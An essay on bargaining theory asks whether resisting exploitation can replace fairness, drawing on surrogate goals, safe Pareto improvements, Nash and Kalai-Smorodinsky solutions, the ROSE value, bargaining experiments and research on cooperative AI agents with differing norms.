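Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018 that AI systems might protect what they care about by adopting a "surrogate goal". Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down Ann's workshop unless she pays him. If she had earlier come to care about a worthless statue as much as the workshop, he might threaten the statue instead. If she then refused to pay and he carried out the threat, she would lose nothing that she originally valued. Baumann's own example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of platinum spheres of one exact diameter, which he chose to be deliberately pointless.

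The change has to be genuine, or at least convincing, and it must not affect her willingness to pay. If she gives in less readily to threats against the statue than to threats against the workshop, the blackmailer will go back to threatening the workshop, and if she gives in more readily, she will attract more threats. A surrogate goal only makes failure less harmful and, unlike a high α, doesn't make her a tougher bargainer.

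Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a "safe Pareto improvement" in 2021 for people who send representatives to play a game for them. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave each of those people at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played.

Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob each send a representative to divide the 100 units from their joint project. Each representative can demand 60 or 40, and if both demand 60, Ann and Bob get nothing. In one equilibrium, each representative demands 60 a third of the time. Both demand 60 in one game out of nine, and Ann and Bob average 40 units each.

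Now suppose an arbitrator can rescue a failed deal, but only 30 each remains after the cost of arbitration. If the representatives value the 30 at its true worth, they have less to lose from a clash, so in the corresponding equilibrium they demand 60 two-thirds of the time. They clash in four games out of nine, and the average is still 40, so Ann and Bob are no better off with the arbitrator.

Ann and Bob do better if both tell their representatives to treat a rescued deal as worth nothing. The representatives then face the same numbers as before and have no reason to bargain differently. When they clash, Ann and Bob get 30 each instead of 0, which raises their averages to about 43. Ann and Bob don't need to know how often their representatives will clash, since the change can't make either worse off. But each must be able to trust that the other's representative has the altered utilities.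 If Bob's representative secretly valued the 30 at 30, it could demand 60 more often, leaving Ann worse off.

In this example, the line between utility function and decision procedure falls in a different place for Ann than for her representative. The representative has a utility function that undervalues a rescued deal, and an ordinary procedure for acting on it. Ann values the deal correctly, and her procedure includes choosing her representative's values. The utility function and procedure can be cleanly separated in both cases, but nobody can set the representative's utility function without considering how the representative and its opponent will bargain.

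### A tactical origin and a sincere motive

Defenders of intrinsic fairness can accept this evolutionary history and deny that it makes fairness tactical. People like sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but someone who drinks a sugar-free lemonade because she likes the taste isn't making a mistake about energy. Similarly, a dislike of unfair offers may have spread because it brought better offers, and Ann may now dislike them for no further reason.

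Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber gave an evolutionary argument for this reply in 2013. In their account, people choose whom to work with. Someone who takes too much loses partners, and someone who accepts too little could do better elsewhere, so competition for partners favours sharing the gains impartially. A person who tried to be fair only when it affected her reputation would have to judge correctly, every time, who might find out and how much that would harm her, while other people looked for signs that she was calculating. The easiest way to seem fair may therefore be to care about fairness.

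Their argument depends on how well people can tell when fairness is to their advantage. If Ann could reliably recognise secret offers, selection would favour accepting low ones in secret and refusing them in public. The harder secret offers are to recognise, the more advantageous a sincere dislike of low offers becomes, even though it sometimes leads her to refuse one she would gain by accepting.

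Partner choice need not produce a concern for fairness, though. Wang and Wu's own model includes people who care first about maximising the pair's total earnings and second about their own payoff, but not about equality. Suppose each pair of such people earns 100, with 70 for one partner and 30 for the other. Two people who each get 30 can leave, form a new pair and toss a coin for the better role, so that each averages 50. When people can recognise each other's preferences, the threat of leaving secures equal shares on average. When they can't, this type may lose out, because someone who proposes a new partnership can't be sure who will accept. The type that still succeeds values only partnerships with its own kind. So selection for being a good partner might produce loyalty to a group rather than the impartiality that Baumard and colleagues expect.

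Still, if Ann cares about fair shares for their own sake, her utility function and her decision procedure can be cleanly separated now, even though her concern has a tactical history. Suppose evolution has given her an α of 1. She could learn to choose by policy instead of act by act, and her α would stay the same. If Bob offered her 20 in a game where no one could have predicted her response, she would still refuse. Her α was once useful because of how proposers reasoned, but she doesn't consult their reasoning when she applies it. This satisfies the test of independence, and her decision procedure can be neutral because the view about shares is in her utility function. Her history doesn't settle whether her α is stable across games or whether an observer could recover it.

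The reply is weaker for an agent that can still rewrite its own goals. Whether it cares about the statue may depend on what it expects blackmailers to do, so changing its decision procedure could also change its utility function. A theorist can try to restore the independence of the two by treating the goals the agent uses to judge possible rewrites as its real utility function, and its concern for the statue as a tactic. This works if the agent would stop protecting the statue once the blackmailers were gone. If it would still protect the statue, it values the statue for its own sake, even though it adopted the goal as a tactic.

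## Whether resisting exploitation is simpler than fairness

Ann's view that she deserves 60 would take a long time to state, because it depends on hours, effort and what she thinks effort is worth. If her utility function and beliefs contain all of that, her decision procedure could be short, general and neutral about who should get what. Resisting exploitation seems a good candidate, since two people with opposite ideas of fairness can both do it. But Dacyn is not convinced that resisting exploitation is much simpler than fairness, and thinks it is clearly not the same as maximisation.

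### Where the fair point comes from

Yudkowsky's rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* takes the fair point as given. Under the rule, Ann accepts less than her fair share only if Bob also gets less than his, whatever she thinks those shares are. If she thinks 99 of the 100 units should be hers, the rule requires her to refuse 98, because Bob would get 2 units and she thinks his fair share is 1.

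Anyone who wants a value-free procedure therefore has to derive the fair point from assumptions that don't already favour some view of fair shares. Nash tried to do this by deriving his rule, which maximises the product of the gains, from a few conditions. The most disputed condition, now called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that two people who would choose a certain bargain from a set should also choose it from any subset that includes it. Nash argues that people who would settle on that bargain anyway should be willing to promise not to pursue the others, so losing the others should make no difference.

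Suppose Ann and Bob's utilities equal their money and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule divides the 100 units 50/50. If a new regulation then caps Ann's share at 50, it removes only divisions they were not going to choose, so Nash's rule still gives 50/50.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive another solution from a different set of four axioms. Each bargainer gets the same fraction of the most they could have got. Without the cap, this again gives 50/50. With the cap, Ann could get at most 50 and Bob at most 100, so she gets 33 and he gets 67, each two-thirds of their maximum. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, explain that this solution gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives and satisfies a monotonicity axiom instead. Roughly, if new options appear but don't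 change the best that each person could hope for, nobody should end up worse off.

Ann will say the cap took away nothing she was going to get. Bob will say a 50/50 split gives her everything she could have had, while he gets only half. Each appeals to a view about what bargainers owe one another, and it is hard to call either a neutral principle of rationality. The two solutions also disagree without a cap. When Bob's utility is his money and Ann's is the square root of hers, Nash's rule gives her 33 units and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her 38.

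Both solutions also start from what happens if talks fail, which rewards people who can make failure worse for others. Suppose Bob can destroy 20 units of Ann's savings if they don't agree, at no cost to himself. Nash's rule now counts keeping her savings as part of her gain, so it maximises

(a + 20)(100 − a),

where a is her share. She gets 40 and Bob gets 60. He has obtained the share he claims for his work just by being able to hurt her.

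In 2022 a LessWrong contributor called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", to remove this advantage. It applies most directly when the players can pay each other and we can measure their utilities in money. For two players, it works roughly as follows:

1. A coin toss decides which player has the initiative.
2. That player works out the most she could earn by committing to a move and paying the other just enough to go along with her. She assumes that otherwise he would simply do whatever was best for himself.
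3. The other player guarantees her that amount, they carry out the plan with the largest total, and he keeps the rest.
4. Each player's value is the average of the two results of the toss.

Bob's power to destroy Ann's savings doesn't help him here. He would gain nothing by using it, so Ann does not pay him to refrain. Diffractor proves that giving players ways to hurt others at no loss to themselves never changes the values. In the symmetric game over 100 units, Ann and Bob would get 50 each whether or not Bob had this power.

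Diffractor also describes the ROSE value as the result when two people use Yudkowsky's rule with ideas of fairness that strongly favour themselves, then split the gain from ending their quarrel equally. On this description, resistance to exploitation helps to produce the fair point instead of presupposing it. But the coin gives each player an equal chance of the initiative, and the players divide the final gain evenly. Someone who thinks effort or need should matter has no reason to accept either assumption.

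The other contested assumption is that the player without the initiative just takes his best option. A commenter describes a baker who has already made bread and can either hand it to Alice or bin it. He gains nothing by binning it, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent, however much she wants the bread. If he phones her before spending $1 on ingredients, she pays $1.01. Either way, she gets almost all the gain. The method gives no weight to the baker's refusal to sell cheaply or to Bob's weapon, because neither man would benefit from following through.

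Ann's refusal of a low offer has the same form. It costs her money and hurts Bob. We could try to separate refusals from blackmail by asking whether someone ends up worse off than if the two had never met. By that standard, Bob's weapon is blackmail, while the baker and Ann are only declining to trade. This distinction seems sensible, and we can draw it without mentioning fair shares. But every refusal passes the test, including Ann's refusal of 98, so we can't use it to separate refusals that resist exploitation from those that attempt it.

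Diffractor also acknowledges that some bargaining games have several ROSE points, that certain conditional threats may still work, and that the method does not follow from more basic facts about how agents behave.

### Why a maximiser would hold out for 99

If resisting exploitation only required maximising well, the procedure would not need a fair point. Ann would work out which rule earned her the most and follow it.

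But the most profitable rule is usually much too greedy. If Bob wants only money and knows Ann's rule before he makes his offer, her best rule is to refuse anything below 99.

This rule resists exploitation, and so does the random response with a claim of 99. Nobody can gain against her by adopting a view that favours themselves more. The requirement to resist exploitation limits what others gain by overclaiming but doesn't stop her from overclaiming, so something else must keep her from claiming more than 60.

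One reply is that Bob can commit too. Suppose each proposer has decided in advance how much he is willing to concede, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A responder with a threshold of t then finds a willing proposer with probability 1 − t/100, so she averages

t(1 − t/100).

The responder's expected earnings are greatest at a threshold of 50. If instead some proposers will concede 60 and the rest 99, a threshold of 60 always succeeds, while one of 99 earns more on average only if more than about 61% of proposers will concede that much. A responder who cares only about money can therefore have good reason to stop at 60.

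The reply explains why she stops, but it takes the proposers' limits for granted. A proposer who cares only about money would concede 99 if he expected responders to hold out for it, and next to nothing if he expected them to give in. His limit of 60 must come from his expectations about responders, his own view of what is fair, or both. If it comes from expectations, the limit is again a matter of convention, and a population in which everyone expected 70 would be just as stable.

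It also matters who commits first, and Diffractor describes how this question can go on forever. Alice chooses an act that takes account of how Bob will react. Bob realises this and chooses his pattern of reactions to influence her. Alice then chooses how she will respond to patterns of reactions, and so on. At the higher levels, each player does best by threatening to hurt the other as much as possible unless the other gives in. Two drivers who reason like this in Chicken, where the first to swerve loses, may both keep going straight because each regards the other's insistence as a threat to ignore. The ROSE value avoids the problem by stopping at the first level, but the theorist has to choose to stop there because maximisation does not require it.

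Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises a related worry that future AI systems might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, because the abilities that make a system intelligent need not make it good at bargaining. That seems right at least for the demand game, where being better at finding best replies does not help two players who have each committed to demanding 60.

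### Measuring what the other side takes

Dacyn adds that we have to measure exploitation in resources rather than utilities. To check whether Ann's way of bargaining resists exploitation, we have to compare how Bob does when he thinks he deserves 40 with how he does when he thinks he deserves 60. Suppose he gets 40 units of money either way. We might put his utility at 40 if he thinks he deserves 40 and is content, but at 20 if he thinks he deserves 60 and minds the missing 20. Measured in utility, his bolder claim seems to have hurt him, even though he got the same amount of money.

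But these numbers come from two different utility functions. Multiplying the second by three doesn't change his preferences, but it raises his utility to 60, so the bolder claim seems to have benefited him. He got 40 in money both times. A procedure that resists exploitation must therefore take into account money, or some other resource, as well as utilities.

Nash's own example shows how a common currency helps us judge whether one bargainer has taken too much. Bill and Jack have a few goods to barter, and under Nash's solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the scales Nash chose, but the scales are arbitrary, so we can't conclude that Bill did better. If the numbers were also what the goods were worth to them in money, and they could pay each other, we could compare their gains. The best exchange would then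 yield a total profit of 18, and Nash's solution would give each of them 9.

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, tested whether money affects real bargainers in a way that utility-based theories leave out. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each could win only his or her own prize. If we set a player's utility at 1 for winning and 0 for not winning, it equals her chance of winning, whatever the prize is worth and however she feels about risk. A larger prize only rescales her utility, so according to Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the players should take 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are.

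Suppose Ann's prize is $5 and Bob's is $20. With 50 tickets each, her chance is worth $2.50 on average and his is worth $10. To make these amounts equal, she needs 80 tickets and he needs 20, which gives each an average of $4. Roth and Malouf found that players who knew only their own prizes tended to share the tickets about equally. When both players knew both prizes, agreements shifted towards equal average winnings, which gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize.

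Roth and Murnighan (1982) followed this up in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* by varying what each bargainer knew. They describe the experiments as challenging the assumption that a game's formal structure contains everything relevant to playing it rationally.

A defender of the utility-function view can answer that the players' utilities always depended on more than their own chances of winning. If Ann dislikes Bob getting a better deal in money than she does, her utilities depend on his prize and change when she learns what it is. This reply is reasonable, and the experiments can't rule it out. But it doesn't help anyone who hoped to avoid comparing resources, because Ann still has to compare her money with Bob's, whether the comparison belongs to her utility function or her decision procedure.

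Even when people know the resources, they may disagree about what to count. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people how to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, both men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body could extract 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's could extract 50 milligrams from either. 82% of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruits and Smith everything else, which provides each man with 800 milligrams.

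In another version, the men differed in taste and the vitamins did not matter. Jones would pay twice as much for grapefruit as Smith would and disliked avocados, while Smith liked both fruits equally. The numbers had the same pattern as before, but only 28% of respondents chose the same division, and most of the others gave Jones more grapefruit. A theory based only on utilities would have to treat the two cases alike. Many people think someone who needs more fruit to stay healthy has a stronger claim than someone who gets less pleasure from it.

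Now suppose Smith asks for 4 grapefruits and all the avocados, which is 16 of the 24 pieces of fruit but exactly half of the vitamins. Whether Jones should resist depends on which measure is right, so Jones again needs a view about fairness before he can apply the rule. Prices would not avoid this, because what people will pay depends partly on how much money they have. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point, that a dollar may matter more to one person than to another.

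Whether resisting exploitation is simpler than fairness depends on which idea of fairness we compare it with. "Split the money equally" requires only a measure of what each person gets. Yudkowsky's rule is clearly more complicated, because it also requires a fair point, the other side's alternatives elsewhere, and a comparison with what the other side would have got by claiming less. But most people's ideas of fairness also involve effort, need and merit, whose weights vary from case to case, and nobody has managed to write them all down. The rule can stay the same while those weights change. Dacyn is therefore right that resistance to exploitation isn't a simple replacement for fairness, though it may be a relatively simple addition to it.

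### When bargainers disagree about the rule

People who disagree about fair shares can also disagree about how to handle the disagreement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this with AI systems that had learned to cooperate but were trained separately. The paper describes a norm mainly by a "welfare function", a formula for deciding which joint outcome is best.

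One of their games has two players who each choose Bach or Stravinsky, over and over again. If their choices match, the payoffs in that round are:

| Both choose | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If their choices don't match, both get nothing. A norm of maximising the total favours Bach, and a norm of helping the worse-off player favours Stravinsky. Nash's product favours tossing a coin between them, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each norm is impartial in the sense that swapping the players' names wouldn't change the outcome it favours, but two agents with different norms can still end up with nothing.

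In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically cooperated with partners they had never trained with. In the games with competing norms, they did somewhat worse with new partners who shared their norm and much worse with partners who didn't. Stastny and colleagues also used a more complicated game in which the players collect coins. They scored each pair on a scale where 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the norms. In one set of pairings, agents that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82 with agents of the same type and 0.12 with agents that also tried to limit inequality. Some agents treated a partner's different norm as cheating and punished it.

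The researchers then built agents that could follow more than one norm. If such an agent sees that its partner is following another norm it recognises, it picks again at random from its own list of norms. It punishes only behaviour that fits no norm on that list. In the pairings just described, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the partner could follow either norm. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

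Flexibility can put a player at a disadvantage, though. Suppose the first player's agent will follow either norm and the second player's agent will follow only the one that favours Stravinsky. They end up with Stravinsky, so the first player gets 2 a round when he might have had 4. The second player therefore benefits from sending a stubborn agent, and so does the first if the other side is flexible. If both send stubborn agents, they get nothing. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem, with the same structure as the one flexibility was meant to solve.

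Stastny and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. Suppose each agent follows its favourite norm, and no partner can gain by departing from that norm. When two such agents meet, neither can get more than the other's norm would give it. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, this means at most 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. If Ann and Bob each think 60 is fair, each can get at most 40, which is what Dacyn's lottery gives them. Dacyn's solution is therefore the best they can do without becoming exploitable. To do better, at least one of them has to be willing to give way.

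They might try to recover the loss by bargaining again. Dacyn's lottery leaves Ann and Bob without a deal 20% of the time. If they start over whenever this happens, each averages 40 from the first round, 8 from the second, 1.6 from the third and so on, which adds up to 50. Nothing goes to waste. But now suppose Ann claims 70 in every round while Bob still claims 60. Talks fail 30% of the time, and her average is

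40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3² × 40 + … = 40/0.7,

or about 57, while Bob's is about 43. Restarting the talks has brought back the reward for exaggeration. Ann and Bob can keep the protection only if they accept that failed talks really are over, and each of them would prefer to start again once the talks have failed.

Diffractor suggests a similar way of choosing between several ROSE points, in which the players treat the choice as a new bargaining game and repeat this as often as necessary. Each round leaves less to argue about, so Diffractor expects the players to get close to an efficient result quickly. A commenter objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount left in dispute. The damage a player can threaten does not necessarily shrink along with that amount.

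Stastny and colleagues allow for "higher-order norms", which are rules for choosing among ordinary norms. These help people who share them. For example, Ann and Bob could both accept that a coin toss should settle disputes about effort, even though they disagree about who worked harder. But if Ann favours a coin toss and Bob favours an arbitrator, they need a further norm, and no argument guarantees that they will reach one they share.

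A mediator can sometimes help with very little information. Gupta and colleagues assume that the mediator does not know the bargainers' utilities and can learn only which way each of them would like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can learn this by asking simple questions, such as whether a person prefers a new proposal to the old one.

They prove that no method can always find Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's from this information. In their example, two agents choose a point between 0 and 1, and the first wants 0 while the second wants 1. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite point, and each has a loss of 1 if they don't agree. Both solutions select the midpoint. If the first agent's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, Nash's solution moves to about 0.60 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to about 0.62. The first agent still wants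 to move towards 0 from every other point, so the mediator can't tell the two cases apart. In expected utility theory, the cases differ in how the first agent feels about risk, and questions about outcomes that involve no risk don't reveal that.

If the mediator moved the proposal in the direction that the agents want on balance, it would stay wherever it began, because the two agents always pull in opposite directions with equal force. Gupta and colleagues therefore give more weight to an agent the further the proposal is from that agent's favourite point. With this weighting, the proposal in the example settles at the midpoint under either cost function. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' costs, their method always approaches settlements that meet a standard condition for efficiency.

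The mediator uses distances between proposals in place of utilities, and these distances serve as a common unit, much as money does. Agents therefore can't gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can still gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose Ann's favourite division is 60/40 and Bob's is 40/60. The method settles on 50/50, halfway between them. If Ann claims that her favourite is 70/30, it settles on 55/45, and she gains 5 units, just as she would if they split the difference.
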